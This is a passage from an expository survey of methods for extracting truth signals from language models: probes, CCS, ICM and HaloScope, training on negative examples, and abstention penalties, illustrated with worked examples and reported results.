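When the corpus does contain the truth, a model may represent it and still output something else. In the Volvo B58 example from Gekhman and colleagues, the model usually answered BMW, but a probe ranked the correct answers highest. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Orgad and colleagues also found that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one.

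Role-play provides cleaner examples, because researchers can check how the model answers out of character. Von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt and used only questions that the model answered correctly. When told to be a conspiracy theorist, the model answered that the government had filmed the Moon landing in a secret studio. The best probe still ranked correct answers above such replies almost every time.

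The models' later behavior supports the same conclusion. Sturgeon and colleagues had the in-character models make a claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The models defended 65% of the true claims that the character would have accepted, but only 14% of the false ones. They often gave up false claims while staying in character.

The Volvo case is more useful than role-play for catching mistakes, because nobody told the model to give a wrong answer. It is also harder to use, because the probe's scores were good only for ranking. Orgad and colleagues found that signals of whether an answer is correct are concentrated in the answer's own tokens and transfer poorly between sets of questions. A probe trained on one kind of question may therefore miss these signals on another, and checking whether it does takes more labeled answers.

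## Finding the truth signal without labels

Separating true from false without labels tests what pretraining alone identifies more directly than a labeled probe does. It is also useful for questions that people can't answer, where nobody can supply the labels. A label-free method has to recognize truth by some other property, and researchers have tried its logical properties, its coherence and its position among a model's activations.

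### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduces *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method that relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each version. The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word, so CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions.

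CCS then trains a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards it for bringing one of the two close to zero.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 for the question about cats. The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. Now swap true and false by replacing every probability p with 1 − p:

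| | p⁺ | p⁻ | Original loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Reversed probe | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The reversed probe has the lower original loss, although it classifies cats as non-mammals, because the second term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) corrected this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by using the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the second term. The two probes then have the same loss, so CCS can't be used to determine which is right.

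This is label switching again. Burns and colleagues scored both versions on the test questions and reported the better one, which uses the test labels to decide which group is true. They also describe a way to decide without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement is the false one. This works in principle if the model can evaluate such combinations, but they didn't use it in their evaluations. The method would also work for any consistent set of beliefs a person might hold, even if those beliefs were false.

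On ten collections of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Most of the models behind these averages had already had some training on labeled tasks. For GPT-J, the one ordinary next-token base model in the study, CCS scored 61.7%, the model's own answers 56.0% and the labeled probe 78.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so on GPT-J the improvement over guessing from CCS was a little over 40% of the improvement from the labeled probe.

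### Other features that fit equally well

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss can't pick out truth, because a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14, so the probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0. "Are lions mammals?" has 15, so it sets p⁺ to 0 and p⁻ to 1. Both terms of the loss are zero for both questions, even though the probe classifies cats as mammals and lions as non-mammals.

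They also proved that we can reverse any of a probe's answers without changing its corrected loss. To reverse an answer, we replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. With 100 questions, this gives 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers with the same loss. Label switching is the special case in which we reverse every answer.

A linear probe may be unable to produce most of these sets of answers from a model's activations, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't show which probe will result from training. The result depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so they tested what happens when a feature other than truth is prominent.

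Researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two simpler label-free methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did the same, some with 100% accuracy.

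In a more realistic version, each prompt included an opinion, again random, from a character called Alice. The methods mostly predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the answer. An instruction-tuned model was more resistant and showed a clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

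The logic behind CCS may contribute little even when the method works. A simpler method, which ignores consistency, takes the difference in activations between the two versions of each question and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. In tests by Burns and colleagues, it scored 70.1%, about one percentage point below CCS. Both methods seem to succeed mainly because they compare two versions of a question that differ in little except truth.

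One reply to the objection is that few features behave like truth, so someone could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues, who attribute this reply to Burns, doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. The experiments with personas also suggest that the list would not be short. But even a long list would be progress, because a few labeled questions on which the candidates disagree could narrow it down quickly, though the method would then no longer be label-free.

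Another response is to remove the distracting features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" and then implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent remaining feature. It proposes first sorting the pairs into clusters and then subtracting the averages within each cluster, which also removes differences such as "Banana" versus "Shed".

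### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. Its method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), looks for a set of true/false labels that fit together, then trains the model on them.

The first part of ICM's score is *mutual predictability*. ICM hides one label, gives the model all the other examples with their labels, and measures the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. For example, a set might contain the claims "5 + 5 = 8", "3 + 4 = 7" and "5 + 5 = 10". If the model assigns each correct label a probability of 0.9 given the other two labeled claims, the total is 3 ln 0.9, or about −0.3. If each label in a muddled set gets 0.3, the total is about −3.6, so the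 correct set scores higher.

Labels can also be easy to predict because they are all the same. The second part of the score, *logical consistency*, is meant to prevent this by subtracting a penalty for each contradiction. For example, two solutions to a math problem can't both be true if they reach different answers. The whole score is

w × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions),

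where w sets the balance between the two parts. There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks an example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways to relabel the two examples and keeps the best.
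4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on.

The last rule lets the search escape from a bad start. ICM accepts a drop of 1 about 61% of the time when T is 2 and less than 1% of the time when T is 0.2.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on base models. Training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on the correct labels for TruthfulQA and for checking solutions to school math problems. It worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless. It also matched training on correct labels for identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, with 80% accuracy compared with 60% for human judges.

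The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant here because the wrong answers include popular misconceptions, so a method that picked what people usually say should do badly. ICM did about as well as the correct labels with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but fell somewhat short of them with the 8-billion-parameter version.

ICM can only find concepts that the model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better, without telling it about the preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

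ICM has a way to resolve label switching that CCS lacks. If "True" and "False" were arbitrary symbols, a fully reversed set of labels could be almost as coherent as the correct one. But a pretrained model has been trained on many sentences that use these words, so it assigns a high probability to "True" after "3 + 4 = 7". The stated consistency rules can't rule out the reversed labels by themselves, since they forbid two conflicting claims from both being true but would allow every claim to be false. ICM presumably also relies on the model's knowledge of how people use the words, which comes from labels already present in the pretraining text, although nobody supplies any for the task.

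### Three challenges and two hopes

The tests of CCS and ICM used convenient data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* made the data less convenient in three ways and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 base models, including CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting. Bootstrapped prompting is similar to ICM but takes less compute. The model labels examples, then uses its own labels as a guide for the next round. For comparison, the researchers trained probes on an easy labeled task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and applied them to the harder tasks.

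The first challenge was a feature more prominent than truth. When the researchers added a professor's opinion to math problems, agreeing at random with a correct or incorrect solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changes in punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changes in tense by less than 2. Cluster-norm, which normalizes within clusters, did not appreciably improve results when the professor's opinion was present.

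The same problem can occur with real statements that have had nothing added to them. In a collection of political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, nearly every method tracked whether a claim was left-wing or right-wing, even when the prompt was about whether the claim was factually correct.

The second challenge was unbalanced classes, which weaken the truth signal available to CCS. Suppose that truth adds 1 to a probe's score for a true version and subtracts 1 for a false one. If "Yes" is the right answer to 99% of the questions, the "Yes" versions average 0.98 and the "No" versions −0.98. After CCS subtracts these averages, the two versions of a typical question score only 0.02 and −0.02. The variance due to truth falls to 4% of what it would be in a balanced set, or to zero if every answer is "Yes", so some other feature can easily dominate.

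Someone who knew the class prior could correct for this, but unlabeled data alone do not determine the prior. Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing their data, which requires already having the labels. One could instead estimate the labels with a weak classifier and use those estimates to rebalance the data. But in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of their study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn that the other two challenges could cause the weak classifier to fail as well.

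The results on math problems only partly fit this explanation. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as we would expect. But when every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as on balanced data, which the researchers found surprising.

A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on labeled number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, so training on a few easy labels is not reliable either.

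The third challenge was questions without a correct answer. The researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat gun ownership, and measured what share of the variation in scores came from the math solutions. A method should give the opinions scores near the middle, which would put the share close to 100%, while treating the two kinds alike would put it at 50%. Every label-free method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the liberal opinions as correct.

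The study also tried two remedies. One trained a probe on the CCS loss and the labeled number comparisons together, hoping to use the labels to rule out irrelevant features. The other combined up to 256 different probes, hoping that some would track truth. On the PolitiFact claims, only combinations of PCA probes tracked factual correctness more than political leaning. These combinations didn't help in a similar test on offensive comments, and neither remedy worked reliably across the three challenges.

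These failures occurred even though the researchers used labels to give the methods some help. They chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified math problems, and they gave each label-free probe whichever sign produced the higher AUROC. Someone using such a method on questions nobody can answer would have neither kind of help, and might not notice when it failed.

### HaloScope

*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) applies the mixture equation to a model's own answers, an unknown share π of which are hallucinations. None of the answers are labeled, so the equation alone isn't enough to separate the hallucinations from the other answers or to identify which group is which.

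HaloScope gets around this by assuming that truthful answers lie closer to the center of the activations and that the direction of greatest variation points to the hallucinations, as Du and colleagues state in slides about the method. It records the activations for each question and answer, subtracts the average, and finds the few directions along which the answers vary most. An answer's score is a weighted average of its squared distances from the center along these directions. HaloScope treats answers that score above a threshold as hallucinations and the rest as truthful, then trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart.

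In a simple case, HaloScope sorts answers correctly only when fewer than half are hallucinations. Suppose all the truthful answers sit at 0 on a line and all the hallucinations at 1. If π is the fraction of hallucinations, the average is also π, and subtracting it puts the truthful answers at −π and the hallucinations at 1 − π. When 20% of the answers are hallucinations, their squared distance from the center is 0.64, compared with 0.04 for the truthful ones, so HaloScope sorts them correctly. When 80% are hallucinations, the distances are reversed and it gets every answer wrong. At 50% the distances are equal, so it can't tell the groups apart.

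In this case, HaloScope does the same thing as the learner who called the larger group true. It could still work if most of the answers were hallucinations, as long as they were much more scattered than the truthful ones. But it would also go wrong if some other difference, such as topic, caused most of the variation.

On TruthfulQA answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.680 for CCS trained on the same answers and 0.810 for a classifier trained with labels. With OPT-6.7B, a base model, HaloScope's AUROC was 0.732. An answer counted as truthful if it was similar enough to a reference answer on an automatic measure. With a different similarity measure, HaloScope's AUROC for Llama-2 was 0.742.

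Du and colleagues write that HaloScope uses no manual annotation, which is true of the training data. However, they chose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold by detection performance on a separate validation set of 100 question-and-answer pairs, and measuring that performance requires labels. The threshold matters most here because it determines how many answers HaloScope treats as hallucinations, and so brings in information about π. For TruthfulQA, the validation set was also fairly large compared with the unlabeled pool of 512 answers. The sign comes from the geometric assumption, though the validation set would favor settings for which that assumption holds.

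The assumption may not hold for every model and layer. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, 2025) includes a plot in which the truthful and hallucinated answers of Llama-3.1-8B overlap heavily in the last layer. But the plot is only two-dimensional, and HaloScope worked best on middle layers. Park's method uses a small labeled set to learn a change to the activations that separates the two groups.

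### Which assumption does the identifying

None of these methods separates true from false on the strength of unlabeled data alone. Each adds an assumption about how the model represents or predicts truth:

| Method | What picks out the two groups | What names the true one | Labels used in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Truth is the most prominent difference left between "Yes" and "No" versions | The test labels | To balance the data and choose the sign |
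| ICM | Correct labels are the easiest to predict from one another | How people use "True" and "False" in text | None to produce the training labels |
| HaloScope | Truth causes most of the variation among answers | Hallucinations lie farther from the average | To choose the layer, directions and threshold |

ICM comes closest to passing the test without labels, and it relies on what the model learned in pretraining about the words "True" and "False". This is evidence against the claim that pretraining alone can never separate true statements from false ones. But ICM, like a labeled probe, would probably fail on a falsehood that appears in the corpus exactly as a fact would.

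## What explicit negative examples change

Statements labeled false can replace some of the assumptions behind label-free methods, but how much they help depends on how a developer uses them.

The simplest way to use negative examples is to train a separate classifier on them, such as a probe, which leaves the language model unchanged. A developer can also train the model itself to give them a lower probability. In reinforcement learning, the negatives are the model's own mistakes. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the low-scoring ones less likely.

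Adding false text to the corpus with a warning attached does not have these effects. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) describes training data in which the comment "DO NOT USE - SQL Injection" came before code with that flaw, which lets attackers run commands on a database. Models trained on such data learned to write the flawed code. The study concludes that developers should count these examples as positive, since nothing in the training penalizes a model for writing such code.

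### A second head for wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the effects of right and wrong answers separately. They gave Mistral-7B, a base model, two small sets of extra weights, which they call heads. They trained the positive head on questions with right answers and the negative head on questions with wrong answers. Each head learned to give its own kind of answer a high probability. To answer a multiple-choice question q, they scored each option a by

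log P₊(a | q) − log P₋(a | q),

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities from the two heads, and chose the option with the highest score.

If the two heads were perfectly accurate, P₊/P₋ would be the best possible score for judging options one at a time. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an option is right are its prior odds multiplied by this ratio, and with four options the prior odds are 1 to 3 for each. For example, the question "Which substance is a compound?" might have "table salt" as the right answer and "salt water" as a wrong one. Suppose the positive head gives "salt water" a probability of 0.02 and "table salt" 0.01, while the negative head gives them 0.04 and 0.002. Scoring with the positive head alone selects "salt water", but the ratios are 0.5 for "salt water" and 5 for "table salt", so scoring with both heads selects "table salt".

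That question comes from ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions. Hamdan and Yuret trained on up to 6,615 of them and tested on 1,172 others. They also used HellaSwag, in which the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text.

| Model and test | Untrained | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
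| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1% | 72.5% | 90.7% |

Most of the improvement on ARC came when the number of wrong answers increased from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points with only eight more training updates. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. The method worked about as well when the untrained base model served as the positive head, so the right answers contributed little.

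Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers used to train the negative head. For the question about compounds, a near-miss was "salt water", an option from the same question. An irrelevant answer was "reduce the energy requirements", a wrong option from another ARC question. An unrelated answer was "is playing the piano", from HellaSwag. Near-misses helped most, but even unrelated text raised accuracy to about 70%.

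The heads' probabilities may explain why near-misses matter. Training on right answers made them more probable but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training the negative head on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers much more probable and right answers less probable, even though this training included no right answers.

### Stored knowledge or the look of a wrong answer

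Hamdan and Yuret argue that wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't teach a model the science it needs for other questions. They conclude that the knowledge must already be in the base model and that the negative examples bring it out.

*OLMES*, a standard for testing language models (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), reports that the same base model, Mistral-7B, scores 78.6% on ARC when it sees all four options together, after five worked examples and no extra training. The usual score for judging each option separately is 60.0%. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) reports a similar gap, 74.6% against 54.1%. So the base model already had most of the information that the two heads used, and comparing the raw probabilities of separate options was a poor way to extract it.

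The negative head may instead learn what wrong options look like, such as their usual length or phrasing. This is a serious problem for HellaSwag, where people wrote the right endings and a program wrote the wrong ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the options without the text they were meant to continue. It chose the right ending 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) points out that a test of common sense loses its validity if the options give away the answer. The 96.3% on HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence of stored knowledge.

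ARC is harder than HellaSwag to answer from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, trained an older model, T5, on only the options. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag, but on ARC it did little better than always choosing the most common letter. Larger models beat that baseline on ARC without seeing the questions, but they may not have done so by recognizing the style of wrong options, because they could sometimes work out the missing question. In 43 cases where Llama-2 proposed an answerable question and then chose the right option, 42% of its questions matched the original in meaning.

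The experiment with irrelevant answers also suggests that style isn't the whole explanation. The irrelevant answers and the near-misses came from the same pool of wrong ARC options, so they were worded similarly. Only the near-misses were paired with their original questions, and they worked better.

The 70% from unrelated text probably has a simpler cause. A head trained on sentences about pianos has learned nothing about wrong science answers, but its probabilities still reflect how common a phrase is. Subtracting them removes some of the advantage that common phrases have. Gu and colleagues describe a standard correction that does this without any negative examples,

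log P(a | q) − log P(a | "Answer:"),

which compares an option's probability after the question with its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. Among the published ARC scores they collected, those for three 7-billion-parameter models are about 3 to 5 points higher with this correction than with a correction for length. The comparison is rough because different groups produced the scores. But a gain of that size would account for the roughly four points between 66.3% and 70%. It would not account for the further 11 points from near-misses.

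Some of those 11 points may come from guessing what test writers tend to choose. Borchmann used GPT-4o to classify the ARC questions and estimated that 31% are hard to answer without comparing the options. Whether "puppy" has the greatest mass, for instance, depends on whether the other animals include an elephant. The two heads never compare options directly. A method that got all the other questions right and guessed at random on these would score about 77%, less than the 81.2% that Hamdan and Yuret report. The heads must therefore have learned that an answer like "elephant" is usually right for such a question, which requires some knowledge of both animals and how tests are written.

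Stored knowledge probably explains most of the gain on ARC. Training the negative head on wrong ARC options without the questions would test this more directly. It is also unclear how much the gain would help with hallucination, because the two heads can't easily write text. Choosing an option is easier than producing an answer, and Chandak and colleagues give an example of a question that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly when given options but incorrectly without them.

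### How many labels are needed

A few labels are enough when the model already separates true statements from false ones. Suppose each statement can be given a score based on the model's activations, and all the true statements score on one side of some cut-off. A researcher who knows neither the cut-off nor the true side can label n random statements and place the cut-off anywhere between the two labeled groups. This will misclassify more than a share ε of statements only if, on one side of the correct cut-off, the labeled sample includes none of the closest ε of statements. The chance of this is at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ. With 72 labels, the chance of misclassifying more than 5% of statements is therefore below 5%, and the same labels show which side is true.

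That is close to the number of wrong answers at which Hamdan and Yuret saw accuracy jump. The match may be a coincidence, since their negative head learns much more than a cut-off. Without an existing separation between true and false, a probe would also have to learn the separating direction from the labels. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097, so it could need thousands of labels in the worst case.

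Labels are far less efficient when the corpus lacks the facts. If the corpus never gives a person's birthday, marking one date as false leaves 364 possibilities. Someone checking dates one at a time would need about 183 labels on average to find the right one, and none of them would help with the next person. A single positive example, the birthday itself, would be enough. The theorem that labeled negatives make hallucinations detectable avoids this difficulty only because its detector eventually receives a label for every statement.

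*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), which trains a classifier on top of unchanged language models, notes that negatives close to the right answer are more informative than random ones. But some supposed negatives are correct, because the names of drugs and organs recur across thousands of exam questions and the answer to one question is often also right for a similar one. The training method has to exclude these repeated answers from the negatives.

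Using a language model to write the wrong answers is inexpensive, but it may give them a recognizable style. On MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question, Chandak and colleagues' classifier chose the correct answer 39% of the time without seeing the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a later version with up to ten options, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, about four times the rate from guessing. A truth classifier trained on such negatives could easily learn to detect machine-written text instead of falsehood.

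### Lowering the probability of falsehoods

*Unlikelihood training*, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to make models less repetitive, adds a penalty for each piece of unwanted text:

−log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model gives it. The penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.1 when p is 0.1, so training concentrates on the unwanted text that the model finds most likely.

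The penalty lowers the probability of a wrong answer but does not determine which other answers gain it. A negative example settles a yes-or-no question because only one other answer remains, but an open question still has many possible answers. In the Volvo B58 example, if training removed BMW, the model's most probable wrong answer, and the other answers kept their proportions, Volvo's probability would rise only from 0.012 to about 0.05.

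*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of answers, a preferred one w and a rejected one l. It minimizes

−log σ(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]),

where π is the model's current probability for an answer, π₀ is its probability before this training, β controls the strength and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the gap between the two answers matters, so the loss can fall while the right answer becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1, the wrong answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the right answer's falls from 0.01 to 0.005. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.62, although the model is now half as likely to give the right answer.

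In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) combined DPO with ordinary next-token training on the right answers. They blame many hallucinations on uneven data. If statements that brand A's shoes are red outnumber statements that brand B's are blue by 1,000 to 1, a model may learn to answer "red" for any brand. Their method finds the 20 wrong answers that the model gives most often to each type of question, picks five at random for each training example, and lowers their probability relative to the right answer. Despite the method's name, Liu and colleagues applied it as further training on finished base models, not during pretraining.

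They tested it on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people, places and works:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Next-token training on right answers alone | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

DPO alone reduced accuracy for all three models, as we might expect if the right answers lost probability along with the wrong ones. But it helped on a second set of questions, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 20.7% to 33.8%. The combination did best on both sets. Other abilities declined moderately. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 71.8% to 66.1% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 83.6% to 81.0% on school math.

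These results show that lowering the probability of likely errors can help a model recall facts it has just learned. Liu and colleagues trained the models on the whole set of PopQA questions three times and describe no separate test questions. Because the models had already seen the answers, the results can't show that negative examples help a model separate true from false on new questions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the method also brings out knowledge the models already had, but their example is doubtful. Asked what Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the right answer, "Yungay Province", 29th among its 50 most likely answers, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. Liu and colleagues call this a latent memory, but the answer repeats a name from the question, so the model could have produced it without having learned the fact.

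A comparison of different negatives is more convincing, and it shows that badly chosen negatives can be worse than none. When Liu and colleagues used generally popular wrong answers instead of the model's own frequent errors, Qwen3-4B scored 24.8%, compared with 30.0% without negatives. Qwen3-8B also scored lower with the popular wrong answers than with no negatives.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar advantage for near-misses in DPO training on reasoning problems. The most effective negatives were coherent solutions that relied on a wrong fact or theorem. A separate scoring model rated them almost as highly as correct solutions. The paper's explanation is that a model has to learn fine distinctions to reject such solutions, but not to reject obviously flawed ones.

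### Penalties for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning produces near-misses automatically, because the wrong answers come from the model itself. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained two small models on math problems by penalizing their wrong answers without rewarding right ones. This often worked at least as well as standard methods that do both. Rewarding only right answers improved the models' first attempts but made their answers less varied, so they solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts.

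The study found that the penalties moved probability toward other answers that were already plausible under the model. This fits the idea that negative examples draw on existing knowledge. It also implies that penalties should work badly when the right answer is not among the plausible ones, as with a birthday missing from the corpus. The best response in that case is to decline to answer, and a model will learn to do so only if declining scores better than guessing.

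Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with a probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p)λ

points from answering. This is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, we set λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

λ = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a confidence threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75, and 9 at 0.9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong, which rewards such guesses.

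A penalty reduces errors at the cost of some right answers. Imagine a model that has a 95% chance of being right on half of its questions, 60% on another 30%, and 10% on the rest:

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 65.5% | 14.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. The first penalty removes more than half of the errors and lowers accuracy by only two points, because the model's answers to the questions it now leaves unanswered were mostly wrong. The larger penalty also removes many correct answers. These results assume that the model can distinguish the three kinds of question.

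Developers have to choose a penalty for errors, and the right one depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question, so that one model can answer more or less readily as required. Most training methods instead use a fixed penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL sets the penalty to 1, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method trains a single model to follow different confidence targets.

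*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But the right reward is difficult to set. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but stopped the model from ever declining to answer, so it hallucinated often.

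Adding a fixed reward for declining can cause the opposite problem, which *KARL* calls an "abstention trap". A common training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose early in training a model gives six wrong answers, at −1 each, and says "I don't know" twice, at 0 each. The average is −0.75, so training reinforces declining. If this happens on enough questions, the model may stop answering before it finds correct answers it could have learned to give. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question.

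*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to avoid such a collapse by estimating the model's chance p of answering each question correctly. Declining earns a reward of 1 − p, so answering has the higher expected reward when p is above one half, the same threshold as with a fixed penalty of 1. The method also adjusts the reward for declining during training, by comparing how often the model declines with how often it should according to the estimates.
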